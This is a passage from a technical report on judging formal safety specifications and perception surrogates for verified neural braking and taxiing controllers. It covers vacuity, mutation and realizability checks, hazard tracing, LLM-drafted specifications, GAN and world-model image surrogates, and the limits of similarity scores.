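A rule can pass vacuously, meaning that its condition never occurs, because the controller works. For example, a rule might say "if the car is within 10 metres of the obstacle and faster than 25 m/s, it brakes fully". The modelled car can stop within 10 metres only if it is travelling at less than about 12.6 m/s, so a controller that prevents every collision never lets the car get that close at more than 25 m/s. But if the team wants the rule in order to reduce the force of unavoidable collisions, it still has no evidence that the car would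 brake, and has to start some runs in that state.

Some formulas contain a part that has no effect, whatever system they describe. *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity* studies these formulas and finds that detecting them is no more complex than simple checks of a property. For example, if a specification forbids braking harder than 3 m/s² and also forbids braking harder than 5 m/s², the second limit has no effect. The assessor should ask why somebody wrote it, since it may have been meant for emergencies, in which case the 3 m/s² limit applies too broadly.

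### Mutation and coverage

A coverage test changes the system, rather than the formula as in a vacuity test, to show which faults the specification would catch. The team makes copies of the controller, called mutants, each with one deliberate fault, and checks them against the specification. If a mutant passes, either the fault makes no difference to safety or the specification is missing a rule.

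Under the specification G (d > 0) ∧ F (v ≤ 0), a controller that never brakes fails from many starting states, as it should. A controller that always applies full braking passes from every starting state where any controller could, which shows that the specification doesn't forbid needless braking. A controller that ignores sensor faults also passes, but this is because the model has no sensor faults.

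No mutant of the controller can violate the second half of this formula, F (v ≤ 0), which requires the car to stop eventually. Even without braking, the modelled car always stops within the benchmark's time horizon, so every possible controller meets this requirement. The vacuity test misses this defect. Replacing F (v ≤ 0) with "false" makes the whole formula false, so the verifier rejects it and the part appears to matter. A team needs both mutation and vacuity tests because they find different defects.

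Teams often report mutation results as a score, such as 90% of mutants caught, but the score depends on which mutants they made. Small random changes to network weights are easy to produce in large numbers, but most will do nothing or cause an obvious crash. The score is more informative if the team takes the faults from the hazard log and makes one mutant for each way the controller could contribute to a hazard.

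### Realizability

Rules can be consistent and still be impossible to follow. "Brake one step before a pedestrian steps out", or G (X pedestrian → brake), is consistent because many runs satisfy it, but no controller can guarantee it without knowing the future. In 1989, Amir Pnueli and Roni Rosner treated realizability as a game in which the controller must follow the rules whatever the environment does. For LTL in general, solving this game can take time doubly exponential in the length of the formula.

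The braking car is much simpler, because the controller has only one command and more braking always shortens the stopping distance. If full braking from the first step doesn't prevent a collision, nothing will. The car needs more than v²/(2 × 7.93) metres. Adding this up over all speeds from 0 to 30 m/s gives the area of the hopeless region:

30³ / (6 × 7.93) ≈ 567

The starting states cover an area of 60 × 30 = 1,800, so no controller can stop the car in time from 31.5% of them. The benchmark's 0.05-second steps lengthen each stop by about 0.025v metres, which raises the share to 32.2%.

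Akinwande and colleagues divide the range into 10,000 cells and report 3,464 of them, or 34.6%, as unsafe. It is tempting to subtract one percentage from the other and blame the networks for the difference. But 31.5% is a share of states and 34.6% is a share of cells. The tool marks a whole cell as unsafe if a single sampled run from it ends in a collision, even if other starting states in the cell are safe. For a fair comparison, the full-braking calculation has to be applied to the corners of each cell, using the benchmark's own definitions: the car fails at d ≤ 0 and succeeds at v ≤ 0. This gives approximately the following:

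| Cells reported as unsafe | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Full braking can't save the car from any state in the cell | 3,120 | 90% |
| Full braking can save it from some states but not others | 195 | 6% |
| Full braking can save it from every state | 145 | 4% |

The tool classified every cell as safe or unsafe, and a sound tool can't verify a cell as safe if it contains a hopeless state. The 3,464 unsafe cells must therefore include all of the first two groups, so at least nine in ten of the reported failures are not the controller's fault. A reader who saw only that 34.6% of cells are unsafe would think the controller was very poor.

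This doesn't make it a good controller. About 6,680 cells contain no hopeless state, and the controller is safe in 98% of them. But in more than half of those, the modelled car would stop in time without braking. Safety depends on braking in the remaining 2,900 or so cells, and the controller fails in about one in twenty of them. A team assessing the networks should report this failure rate and write a separate rule for the hopeless states, such as braking fully to reduce the impact speed.

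The realizability calculation also gives the controller an unrealistic advantage by assuming that it has the true distance to the obstacle. This doesn't matter if the controller can always brake fully, which requires no camera, but it does once the team forbids needless braking. Suppose the car must brake when the distance falls to its stopping distance, and must not brake while the distance is more than 4 metres greater than that. The controller can satisfy both rules if it has the true distance, but not if its estimate can be off by 3 metres in either direction. When the estimate is 2 metres more than the stopping distance, the true distance may be 1 metre less than the stopping distance, so the car must brake, or 5 metres more, so it must not. The gap between the two limits has to be at least 6 metres, twice the largest error. An assessor should therefore check realizability using only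 the information the controller will have in operation.

### Tracing each rule to a hazard

None of these checks can find a rule that nobody wrote, except by luck when a mutant happens to expose it. For that, the team has to work from the hazards. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), developed by Nancy Leveson and colleagues at MIT, is a widely used method. The analysts list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram of who or what controls what, including the feedback each controller receives. For every command in the diagram, they ask in which circumstances it could be unsafe in each of four ways. For the braking command, the result might look like this:

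| How the command can be unsafe | Example | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| It is missing | The car doesn't brake for a stopped van | G (d > 0) |
| It comes when it shouldn't | The car brakes for a shadow on an empty road | G (no obstacle → u = 0) |
| It comes too early or too late | The car brakes too late to stop | G (d > 0); early braking needs its own limit |
| It ends too soon or lasts too long | The brakes release after the stop and the car rolls forward | G (d > 0), but not the "until" formula |

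The team can't express the rule about the empty road in the benchmark because every run has an obstacle. It would first have to extend the environment model to allow runs without one.

The team should trace each hazard to a rule, to find gaps in the specification, and each rule back to a hazard. A rule that traces to no hazard may be left over from an earlier design, or it may protect against something that everyone has forgotten to record, so the team should find out which before deleting it. A link in a database is very weak evidence by itself that a rule prevents harm. To test a link, the assessor can assume that the car obeys the rule perfectly and try to describe a run in which the hazard still causes harm. Such a run is easy to find for G (d > 0): the car stops one centimetre short of the van, and the car behind pushes it forward.

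Requirements can also get lost between one level of a design and the next. *Fighting AI with AI* (Mavridou, Gopinath and Păsăreanu, 2025) cites the report on the loss of the Mars Polar Lander as evidence that requirement errors can be catastrophic. The lander's legs were known to produce a false touchdown signal as they unfolded. The system requirements ruled out using the signal that early, but the software requirements didn't state the danger explicitly. The lander was most probably lost in 1999 because its software treated the false signal as a landing and shut down the engines about 40 metres above the surface.

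Bloomfield and Rushby consider it extremely difficult to write and validate good safety requirements, and even harder to analyse hazards. They accept that modern notations allow some automated checks, but think the process as a whole depends on human skill and experience. They also advise against writing safety requirements as constraints in an executable prototype, because this raises implementation questions too early. The benchmark's rule illustrates the risk. It concerns distance and speed because the simulator has variables for them, and it doesn't address the empty road.

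### Checking agreement with intent

The obvious way to find out whether a specification expresses what people want is to show it to them. Siu and colleagues tested how well this works by showing 62 adults STL rules for a robot team playing a simple game of capture the flag on a grid. To win, the team had to avoid opponents and bring the flag home. Participants decided whether the rules guaranteed a win, allowed a loss, or couldn't be followed. Each participant judged 30 cases and earned money for every correct answer.

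Participants were right 45% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected from guessing evenly among the three answers. Most answers were correct when the rules guaranteed a win, but most were wrong when the rules allowed a loss, because people tended to approve whatever they saw. They were almost equally confident whether they were right or wrong. Familiarity with formal methods helped a little. Putting the formula into English or drawing it as a decision tree made no significant difference.

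The participants were mostly members of the public with a few minutes' training, and only 13 of the 62 rated themselves as familiar with formal methods. Engineers who review rules for a system they know well would probably do better, but few researchers have checked. Siu and colleagues found 25 papers that described formal specifications as interpretable, and none had tested this on anyone except its own authors. A reviewer's approval of a formula is therefore weak evidence of safety, particularly because the participants' most common mistake was to accept a rule that permits harm.

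A single run is easier to judge than a formula. The team can generate runs close to the boundary of each rule, some permitted and some forbidden, and ask drivers, test engineers and accident investigators whether they agree with each classification. Few people will notice that (d > 0) U (v ≤ 0) stops applying once the car has stopped, but anyone can object to an animation in which the car stops and then rolls into a van. Permitted runs deserve more attention than forbidden ones, because the team will usually discover that a rule is too strict when the controller breaks it.

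To help find the runs worth showing, a second engineer can write a formula from the same English sentence without seeing the existing formula. For LTL, a program can then decide whether the two formulas are equivalent and, if they aren't, produce a run that satisfies only one of them. Discussing that run is much more productive than discussing notation. If the English sentence is incomplete, though, the two formulas may be equivalent and have the same gap.

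A written requirement may be incomplete because nobody thought to say the rest. Shaw's *Correctness, confidence, and context* (2026) describes a written requirement as a proxy for the actual need, which also depends on knowledge that people never put into words. In one of her examples, a chemical company moved its monitoring into a central control room, and the plant became harder to control than the company expected. Experienced operators had been detecting problems early from smells and sounds as they walked around, but they probably wouldn't have listed "smell" if someone had asked for their requirements. So stakeholders should invent situations of their own, ideally in the car or at the plant, as well as judge the runs that the team brings them.

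A safety rule needs a matching rule about progress, because a car that never moves satisfies G (d > 0) ∧ F (v ≤ 0). For a delivery robot, the progress rule might be that it reaches its destination. For emergency braking, it is that the system doesn't intervene when there is nothing to brake for. Progress rules should have a deadline, because a test of limited length can't show that a robot will never arrive, but it can show that the robot didn't arrive within ten minutes. The team also has to repeat the consistency and realizability checks to make sure the deadline doesn't conflict with the safety rules.

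### Drafting specifications with language models

Mavridou and colleagues propose a tool called REACT, which combines several of these checks with a large language model. The user types a requirement in ordinary English, and the process continues as follows:

1. The language model rewrites the requirement as several candidates in restricted English, which has a fixed grammar so that each sentence has only one meaning.
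2. The tool works out where the candidates differ and shows the differences as concrete runs, which the user accepts or rejects.
3. A conventional program, such as NASA's requirements tool FRET, translates the remaining candidate into temporal logic.
4. The tool checks the whole set of requirements for conflicts.
5. It generates test cases, each linked to a requirement.

With this process, a user could choose the right formula for the braking rule without reading any of the candidates. If the candidates were the three formulas in the first table, and she rejected the run in which the car stops and then rolls forward, only G (d > 0) ∧ F (v ≤ 0) would remain. But all three permit needless braking, so comparing them would not reveal this flaw. *Fighting AI with AI* is a research proposal and does not measure how often users end up with the requirement they meant.

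*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, an agenda from October 2026, similarly recommends that engineers treat specifications written by language models as candidates and check their syntax, types, satisfiability, links to system requirements and agreement with observed behaviour. It describes two existing tools that follow this pattern for self-driving cars. TARGET turns traffic regulations into a structured description and then into simulator scenarios. SAFE does the same with accident reports, including sketches of the road.

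The agenda also cites work on ordinary software in which a model proposes a specification, a verifier checks it, and the system refines it until it can be verified. This makes sense for an intermediate step in a proof, where any true statement that completes the proof will do, but it would be dangerous for a safety requirement. If the car can't stop in time from 30 m/s and the system keeps adjusting the rule until the proof succeeds, it will end up with a rule that the car already obeys. People should decide whether to accept each change that weakens a safety requirement, and the assessor should review the history of those changes.

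Translation accuracy scores are imprecise when the test set is small. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) compared several language models, including small and inexpensive ones, on 15 requirements that the researchers had first translated by hand. They chose the requirements to cover common patterns, such as "always", "eventually" and "A must follow B". With 15 requirements, each mistake lowers the score by almost 7 percentage points, and even a perfect score would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with an error rate of up to 18% on similar requirements.

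The scoring method also matters. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026) deals with formulas about what a group of agents can achieve whatever the others do. A translation counts as correct if it matches the reference exactly or if another language model judges that it means the same. The researchers sensibly used the judge that agreed best with humans and never let it grade its own work. An assessor should still look at the exact matches and the judge's approvals separately, because a judge may overlook the same subtle error that the translator made. Plain LTL doesn't require a judge, since a program can decide exactly whether two formulas are equivalent.

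Other researchers try to prevent errors. *LTLGuard* (2026) combines compact language models with symbolic reasoning, and *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) breaks each requirement into a hierarchy of parts before translating it. Such methods can remove malformed or contradictory formulas, but they are less effective against a formula that is well formed and consistent but doesn't match the intended requirement. Most of the game models in Djaffal and colleagues' study, for example, passed a mechanical audit but did not match the reference.

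A formula for "when an obstacle appears, the car brakes" can pass logical checks and still be wrong. A translator might write obstacle → F brake. Without a G in front, the rule applies only to the first step of a run, so the car may ignore every obstacle that appears later. With the G added, the formula still has no deadline, so a car that brakes after the collision satisfies it. Both formulas are syntactically correct and consistent, and neither is vacuous if some runs begin with an obstacle in view. Testing them against a well-chosen run exposes both errors.

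Accuracy is also higher per requirement than for a whole specification. If a model translates 95% of requirements correctly and its errors are independent, a set of 50 has a 92% chance of containing at least one mistake. The 92% figure is the relevant one for a safety claim that rests on all 50.

### Whether specification will remain the bottleneck

The October 2026 agenda calls constructing precise specifications and tests a persistent bottleneck. Mavridou and colleagues think translating requirements into formal logic is slow because it requires experts, and they expect language models to help with large sets of requirements. They are probably right about the translation, because a model can draft a formula in seconds and solvers can discard the worst drafts without human help. A team that once had time to formalise only ten of its requirements may soon be able to formalise all of them.

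Translating requirements faster doesn't improve them, and Bloomfield and Rushby trace aviation's failures to the requirements. If a language model had flawlessly translated the requirements for the 737 MAX's software, the result still wouldn't have accounted for a faulty sensor.

Language models may help here too, since they can read thousands of accident reports and suggest hazards that a team has missed. According to the agenda, they will also be able to point out missing assumptions. Shaw is more doubtful, because little of the knowledge that shapes people's judgement appears in the records that models learn from. Greater intelligence alone won't solve this, because the models would still lack the information. A model that interviews operators and shows them simulated runs might uncover some of this knowledge, but nobody has yet shown that it would find more than a skilled human analyst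 does.

More immediately, checking is likely to become the bottleneck. A model can draft hundreds of plausible formulas in an afternoon, which someone then has to approve or reject. In Siu and colleagues' experiment, people were worst at rejecting rules that look right but permit harm. A team can measure how reliable its reviewers are by mixing in a few formulas with known errors. A reviewer who accepts half of the planted errors has probably accepted a good share of the real errors too.

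## Assessing models of what a learned perception system sees

The braking controller receives a camera image, so the environment model has to cover which images can arrive at each distance from the obstacle, as well as the distance itself. Those images depend on the obstacle's shape and colour, the light, the road surface, the lens and whatever else is in view, and nobody has equations for all of this. If the controller received the exact distance instead, two equations would describe everything it reacts to.

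Allowing every possible image doesn't help. The number of possible 32 × 32 greyscale images with 256 brightness levels has more than 2,400 digits. Some of these images show an empty road, and if the verifier has to allow for an empty road when a van is ten metres ahead, no controller that relies on the camera can pass. The team therefore needs a perception surrogate, a model that takes the car's state and produces the images the real camera could plausibly deliver in that state.

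### What can stand in for the camera

*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) replaces the camera with a generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN has a generator, which produces images, and a discriminator, which is trained against it to distinguish those images from real ones. Here the generator receives the vehicle's state and a few extra inputs called latents, which are random numbers during training. Different latents give different images of the same state. Connecting the generator to the controller produces a single network that existing verifiers can analyse, with a handful of numbers as input and a command as output.

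In *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025), Geng, Li and colleagues use a world model without random latents, so it produces exactly one image for each state. They argue that random latents have no physical meaning, so a team has to set wide limits for them, and the verification then includes images that the camera never produces. In their four test systems, the verifier's range of possible safety margins was 1.9 to 69 times narrower with the deterministic model than with a GAN. However, real images of the same state vary, and a proof about a deterministic model covers only one appearance of the obstacle in one light.

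Akinwande and colleagues kept the latents and gave them a physical meaning. In the colour version of the braking benchmark, their only latent is the sun's altitude, from 0° at the horizon to 90° overhead. The network builds a coarse picture from the distance and speed, doubles its resolution three times, and then uses the sun's altitude to rescale and shift the values in each channel of the picture. A proof over the whole range establishes that the modelled car stops in time whatever the height of the sun, a result that a driver can understand.

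For simple scenes, a team may not need a learned surrogate. In *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025) build the mapping from states to images out of geometric transformations, which a verifier can bound. This approach suits runway markings better than street scenes, and Cai and colleagues think geometric camera models can't be applied to complex scenarios.

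A model of perception can also leave out images. *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (2021) describes the perception network's output as a range that depends on the true value. The method learns the centre of the range from data, adjusts its size and shape so that the controller is safe for every estimate inside it, and then measures how well the range matches the real network. Lin and colleagues use a simpler model, which adds a bounded error to the true state. An engineer can read a statement such as "at 30 metres, the estimate lies between 28 and 31 metres" and test it on a road with a separate distance sensor. But such a range doesn't show whether low sun or a dirty lens causes the worst errors, so the proof has to allow for those errors at every moment.

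### The taxiing and braking results

In the taxiing benchmark by Katz and colleagues, an aircraft rolls along a runway at 5 m/s in a flight simulator. A network estimates its heading and its distance from the centreline from images taken by a camera on the wing, and a formula turns these estimates into a steering angle. The aircraft must stay within 10 metres of the centreline. To make verification feasible, Katz and colleagues reduced each 200 × 360 pixel colour frame to 8 × 16 pixels in greyscale. They proved that, for the images their generator can produce, an aircraft that starts on the runway pointing within 10° of straight ahead settles near the centre within 16 seconds.

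Akinwande and colleagues use the taxiing benchmark only to compare image quality, because others have already verified it. They use the braking benchmark for both image quality and verification. It has a greyscale and a colour version, each with its own GAN and perception head (the network that estimates distance from the image). The images are 32 × 32 pixels.

They scored the surrogates on frames that they had kept out of the world models' training. One score is the root mean square error (RMSE) of the pixels, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. The other is structural similarity (SSIM), which compares two images x and y in small windows and averages the results:

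SSIM = (2μₓμᵧ + c₁)(2σₓᵧ + c₂) / ((μₓ² + μᵧ² + c₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + c₂))

Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the brightness in the window, and σₓᵧ is the covariance between the two images, which is high when both are bright and dark in the same places. The small constants c₁ and c₂ prevent division by zero. Identical images score 1.

| Benchmark | Surrogate | Parameters | RMSE | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
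| Taxiing | Large GAN | 2.76 million | 0.0414 | 0.855 |
| Taxiing | Small GAN, trained to copy a large one | 232,000 | 0.0407 | 0.849 |
| Taxiing | World model | 50,000 | 0.0368 | 0.867 |
| Taxiing | World model | 136,000 | 0.0330 | 0.898 |
| Taxiing | World model | 231,000 | 0.0320 | 0.904 |
| Braking, greyscale | GAN | 430,000 | 0.1862 | 0.449 |
| Braking, greyscale | World model | 30,000 | 0.1667 | 0.713 |
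| Braking, colour | GAN | 3.86 million | 0.1908 | 0.489 |
| Braking, colour | World model | 29,000 | 0.1181 | 0.823 |

Part of the world models' lead comes from how the test works. SSIM is one of the two terms in their training objective, so they were trained partly to score well on it. The colour world model also received the actual height of the sun for each frame, while the GANs had to use the middle of their latent range. The GANs' training images for braking are unpublished. If those images came from a different map or camera position, the GANs score lower for faithfully reproducing another scene. On taxiing, though, the small GAN had the advantage of copying a large GAN that had trained on the held-out frames, and it still scored lower than the smallest world model.

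For verification, the tool divides the starting states into 10,000 cells and treats each cell as follows:

1. It simulates 5,000 runs from random points in the cell. If any run hits the obstacle, the cell counts as falsified.
2. Otherwise, it computes an over-approximation of the car's possible states, step by step. The cell counts as verified if the car has certainly stopped before its distance can reach zero.
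3. If that fails, it tightens the bounds and splits the cell, usually into at most 36 parts.
4. For the parts that remain, it analyses several steps at once, so that the bounds keep track of how each step depends on the one before.
5. Finally, it works backwards from the collision and tries to show that the car's possible states partway through the run include none from which it could still hit the obstacle.

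| | Greyscale, with the GAN | Colour, with the world model |
|---|---|---|
| Cells verified | 6,536 | 4,677 |
| Cells falsified | 3,464 | 3,498 |
| Cells unresolved | 0 | 1,825 |
| Computing time | 1,043 GPU-hours | 550 GPU-hours |
| SSIM of the surrogate | 0.449 | 0.823 |
| Perception head | Convolutional, as released | Convolutional, in place of the released attention head |

Working backwards settled most of the verified cells, 3,774 in greyscale and 4,216 in colour. Analysing several steps at once settled only three greyscale cells and no colour cells, and Akinwande and colleagues don't yet know why it helps so little. The tool had not yet analysed 1,822 of the 1,825 unresolved colour cells. If these cells are as hard as the last greyscale ones, the full colour benchmark will take about 3,600 GPU-hours.

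An unresolved cell is weak evidence about the car, because it may result from the verification method. Cai and colleagues verified 2,669 of the greyscale cells and left 3,868 open. Their simplest method couldn't prove any cell safe, even one where the car is almost stationary and far from the obstacle. The method rounds the car's possible positions up to whole cells after every step. A car at 0.3 m/s moves 1.5 centimetres in 0.05 seconds, but if that takes it over the edge of a cell, the modelled car could be anywhere in the next one, up to 60 centimetres closer to the obstacle. After 100 such steps, the modelled car might be at the obstacle.

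### What the complete proof covers

The greyscale GAN has a complete result, with no unresolved cells, but also the lowest SSIM in the table. The colour world model is far more faithful, with a similarity of 0.823, but its result is incomplete.

The two sets of cell counts can't show the effect of a better surrogate, because the systems also differ in colour and perception head. Akinwande and colleagues trained a greyscale world model, with an SSIM of 0.713, but report no verification with it. Verification with that model would isolate the surrogate's effect, because the camera images and the perception network would stay the same.

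A poor surrogate matters only where the images affect the outcome. In roughly 3,800 cells, the modelled car stops in time without braking, whatever the images show. Outside those cells, the proof depends on the images in about 2,750 verified greyscale cells and at least about 900 verified colour cells. A team should report the surrogate's fidelity separately for these image-dependent cells, because an average over all frames includes the others too.

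### Why similarity scores miss dangerous errors

Suppose a stopped van fills 3 × 3 pixels of a 32 × 32 frame, and a surrogate copies the frame except that it shows road where the van should be. If the van and the road differ in brightness by 0.5, the RMSE is √(9 × 0.5² / 1,024), or 0.047. SSIM uses windows of 7 × 7 pixels here, and at most 81 of the 676 windows include part of the van, so the score stays at about 0.88 or higher. This surrogate scores better than every braking surrogate in the table on both measures, even though it leaves out the obstacle. A surrogate that makes every pixel brighter by 0.2 has a worse RMSE than all of these surrogates, but it may not change the distance estimate.

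Experiments by Geng and colleagues show the same problem in trained models. In one test system, MountainCar, a standard exercise in which a car has to reach the top of a hill, they trained one surrogate only to match images. They trained a second to match the controller's commands as well, by adding a penalty whenever the controller responds differently to the generated image and the real one. The first surrogate had a lower image error (0.0023 against 0.0029), but its average command error was higher (0.248 against 0.018), and its runs departed from the real ones by 3.05% of the state range instead of 0.07%. When they increased the penalty a thousandfold, the second surrogate's image error rose to 0.0143, but its runs were as accurate as before.

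The image part of their training also gives more weight to the pixels that most affect the command. The program covers one patch of a real image at a time, records how much the command changes, and weights each pixel by the average change across the patches that cover it. An assessor could score a finished surrogate with the same weights, and the missing van would then count heavily.

A surrogate that has learned to reproduce one controller's commands may be wrong for another. Geng and colleagues say that with a very large penalty, the model fits the controller instead of the camera. A team that retrains its controller would have to test such a surrogate again and probably retrain it too. Akinwande and colleagues avoid this by training on images alone, but they then have to check the commands separately.

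### Comparing what the network and the car do

A more direct test is to give the perception network a real frame and a generated frame of the same state and compare its estimates. Katz and colleagues did this for the aircraft and found similar errors on both kinds of image. Akinwande and colleagues plot the median estimate from each surrogate's images with a band containing the middle half of the estimates. The band leaves out the highest and lowest quarters, where a dangerous error would be.

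For a braking car, the sign of the difference matters. If the network estimates a distance of 33 metres from the real frame and 30 from the generated one, the real car will brake later than the modelled car. The team should therefore report the largest positive difference (real minus generated) at each distance, not the average.

If the surrogate has latents, the proof covers a range of images for each state, which comparing single images doesn't test. The team can instead compute the network's lowest and highest estimates over all permitted latents and check whether its estimate from the real frame lies between them. If the surrogate's images at 30 metres produce estimates from 29.2 to 30.6, and a real frame at that distance produces 31.4, the proof doesn't cover that frame. This check applies the containment relation for environment models to the network's output, where it is much easier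 to satisfy than pixel by pixel.

Katz and colleagues ran a similar check on pixels, which they call a recall metric. For each training image, they searched the latents for the closest image that the generator could produce for the same state. One of their generators produced only images of the gaps between the painted dashes on the centreline, although each image looked plausible alone. Because the check used training images, it does not cover conditions missing from the training data.

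The team also has to compare whole runs, because small errors in one direction can add up over many steps, while larger errors in different directions partly cancel. In the braking system of Geng and colleagues, the deterministic model trained only on images had an average command error of 0.026, against 0.123 for the GAN, yet both models' runs differed from the real ones by about 5.3% of the state range. Differences of a percentage point mean little here, since the final model's figure was 4.45% in one experiment and 3.65% in another with the same settings.

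(Their car is not the benchmark's car. It slows by only 0.3 to 0.55 m/s² without braking, which adds to the doubt about the benchmark's 2.53.)

Geng and colleagues averaged the error in the state over 20 starting points, and Katz and colleagues compared runs from nine. For a safety claim, it is more informative to compare the outcomes named in the specification. The team should look for starting states from which the car stops in time with the surrogate but hits the obstacle with the real camera. If a test of 20 random starts finds none, up to 14% of starts could still have this problem, at 95% confidence.

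Choosing the starting states carefully makes the test more demanding. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022) points out that some vision errors matter more for safety than others. It combines reachability analysis with simulation to compute the states from which a vision-based controller ends in failure. The most useful starting states are near the boundary of this set, where a small difference between real and generated images can determine whether the car stops in time.

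### What a range of latents covers

The greyscale GAN has four random latents. Cai and colleagues describe each as drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, but the verification considers only values between −0.01 and 0.01. Each latent has a 0.8% chance of falling in this range, and all four do so together about four times in a billion. If the training matched this description, the complete proof covers little more than a single image for each distance.

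Katz and colleagues also narrowed the range of their latents from [−1, 1] to [−0.8, 0.8], because latents near the edge often produced images with artefacts. This removed 36% of the possible combinations, but they checked that the recall metric hardly changed. This is the right evidence to ask for, because it shows that the remaining range can still produce images close to the training images.

A narrower range makes a proof easier, so teams have an incentive to choose a narrow one. If the range limits random latents to 0.01, an outsider can't object, because nobody knows which conditions that limit excludes. If a team instead limits the sun's altitude to between 20° and 90°, anyone can see that the proof no longer covers dawn, dusk or much of a northern winter.

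Naming a latent after a physical condition doesn't guarantee that it covers that condition. Akinwande and colleagues' formal description of the braking system lets lighting and weather vary, but the surrogate has no input for rain, night or the direction of the sun. It does have an input for the sun's altitude, which it uses to apply the same scaling and shift across a whole channel of the picture. This can change the brightness and contrast, but has limited ability to lengthen a shadow or place glare in one corner, which are the effects of low sun most likely to confuse the network.

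There is also little data for low sun. Akinwande and colleagues recorded 240 simulator runs, each with one sun altitude, and held out 50 for testing. If the altitudes are evenly spread, about 27 of the 240 runs have the sun within 10° of the horizon, including five or six of the test runs. The overall SSIM of 0.823 would barely change if the model were poor on those test runs, so an assessor should ask for the results at each sun altitude.

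In these recordings the sun stays still during a run, but in the verification it can take a new altitude at every step. It can be overhead in one frame and on the horizon 0.05 seconds later. This makes a proof conservative, because the runs that the verifier considers include those with a constant sun. A falsified cell is less certain, because the crash may happen only if the sun's altitude changes during the run. The team can check by replaying the run with a constant altitude. In this benchmark, about 3,320 cells contain a state from which even full braking fails, so the changing altitude could explain the crash in only roughly 180 falsified colour cells.

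The team could instead treat the altitude as part of the state and hold it constant for the run. The proof would then be less conservative, but dividing the altitude into ten bands would produce ten times as many cells.

A probabilistic model can greatly underestimate risk if it lets conditions vary independently from frame to frame. Suppose low sun blinds the camera throughout one approach in ten. If the model samples the sun's effect separately for each frame, the probability of ten blind frames in a row is one in ten billion. On the road, it is about one in ten, because the sun's position barely changes during an approach. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) builds a probabilistic model of perception from sample runs and validates the resulting guarantee in an offline deployment setting. Validating such a model requires whole recorded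 runs, because shuffling the frames would hide the dependence between successive frames.

### Accurate networks and verifiable networks

Images make verification harder even with a good surrogate. Geng and colleagues measured how much wider the sets of states they computed were than the states the modelled system actually reached. On average, 67% to 78% of the excess came from the surrogate and controller networks, and the rest came from the equations of motion. The choice of perception network therefore strongly affects how much a team can prove.

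Akinwande and colleagues compared three perception heads on the colour world model, each with a budget of about 10 GPU-hours. A convolutional network applies the same small filters across the whole image. An attention network is harder to bound because it lets every part of the image influence every other part.

| Perception head | Parameters | Cells verified | GPU-hours | Mean distance error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
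| Convolutional | 98,000 | 120 | 9.75 | 0.384 m |
| Attention, small | 112,000 | 55 | 9.91 | 0.383 m |
| Attention, released size | 1.73 million | 10 | 9.67 | 0.166 m |

The two small heads are equally accurate on this measure, so a team can choose the one that is easier to verify. The large head is more than twice as accurate but takes nearly an hour per cell, compared with five minutes for the convolutional head.

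Whether the extra accuracy is worth giving up the proof depends on where the errors occur. If the large head only improves ordinary estimates by 20 centimetres, the team can use the small one and make the car stop a little earlier. But the large head may also recognise a grey van in fog that the small one misses. Such a rare error hardly affects the mean, and a proof about the small head wouldn't reveal it unless the surrogate produces images of grey vans in fog. In that case, the large head could be safer even though it is unverified. To decide, a team needs to compare the largest errors of both heads in difficult conditions.

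Teams can also change the controller to make a proof easier. When Cai and colleagues lowered the control frequency from 20 to 10 commands a second, the share of unresolved cells fell from 38.7% to 7.4%, and the number of cells with a simulated crash rose from 3,463 to 3,521. Many teams would accept a slightly worse controller that they know much more about. But the proof covers the car only if it runs at the lower frequency and uses the same perception head as the proof. The colour results, for instance, apply to a head that Akinwande and colleagues trained themselves, not to the one released with the benchmark.

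Making a surrogate easier to verify doesn't always make it less accurate. The 29,000-parameter world model reproduces the colour frames better than the 3.86-million-parameter GAN, whose verification problem doesn't fit in the memory of an H100, a large data-centre processor. But all of these images are tiny, and a surrogate for a full-resolution camera would be much harder to build and verify.

### From simulated frames to a real camera

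Akinwande and colleagues trained and tested their world models only on simulated frames. They acknowledge that their guarantees hold for the surrogate system, and that they measured how closely the surrogate matches the camera it replaces but have no formal guarantee of it. They computed the bounds in 32-bit arithmetic and don't claim that the proof holds despite rounding errors in the software library that calculates them. Geng and colleagues likewise limit their certificates to the surrogate, and expect their model to perform poorly with cluttered backgrounds and large changes in lighting.

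The SSIM of 0.823 therefore measures only how closely the world model matches the CARLA simulator. To compare the model with a real road, the team can record the real camera's frames during the conformance tests with the dummy vehicle and run the perception network on them. The team can then compare the network's estimates with the range that the surrogate allows at the same distance.

The real estimates will sometimes fall outside that range, say by up to 2 metres above the surrogate's highest estimate. The team can add an error of up to 2 metres to the surrogate's estimates and rerun the verification. If the proof still succeeds, it also covers real images that the surrogate can't produce, as long as they shift the estimate by no more than 2 metres. The proof then depends on a measured limit for the network's error, which the team can keep checking with a separate distance sensor.

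## Setting and judging requirements for learned components

A team that has measured errors of up to 2 metres in a network's distance estimates still has to decide whether that is accurate enough. For a conventional component, engineers would check the component's specification. A perception network usually has no specification, and *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) gives this as the reason the safety of such systems is hard to analyse.

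### Why nobody can write down "detect every pedestrian"

Two people watching a recording would nearly always agree on whether a car met the requirement "detect every pedestrian in the car's path". But a verifier that analyses the network needs the requirement as a formula about the network's input, which is a grid of brightness values, and nobody knows how to write that formula. It would have to pick out the grids that show a pedestrian, including a child half hidden by a van, but not a life-size figure on a poster. A program that could sort the images correctly would itself be a pedestrian detector and would need its own specification. Engineers would face the same difficulty if they wrote the detector by hand, because the difficulty lies in the task.

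*From Failure to Alignment* (2026) contrasts a learned pedestrian detector with a conventional braking controller. The controller has an explicit rule to brake when the detector reports a pedestrian within a set distance. The detector has no such rule, and it has to recognize people of every size, in any clothing and light.

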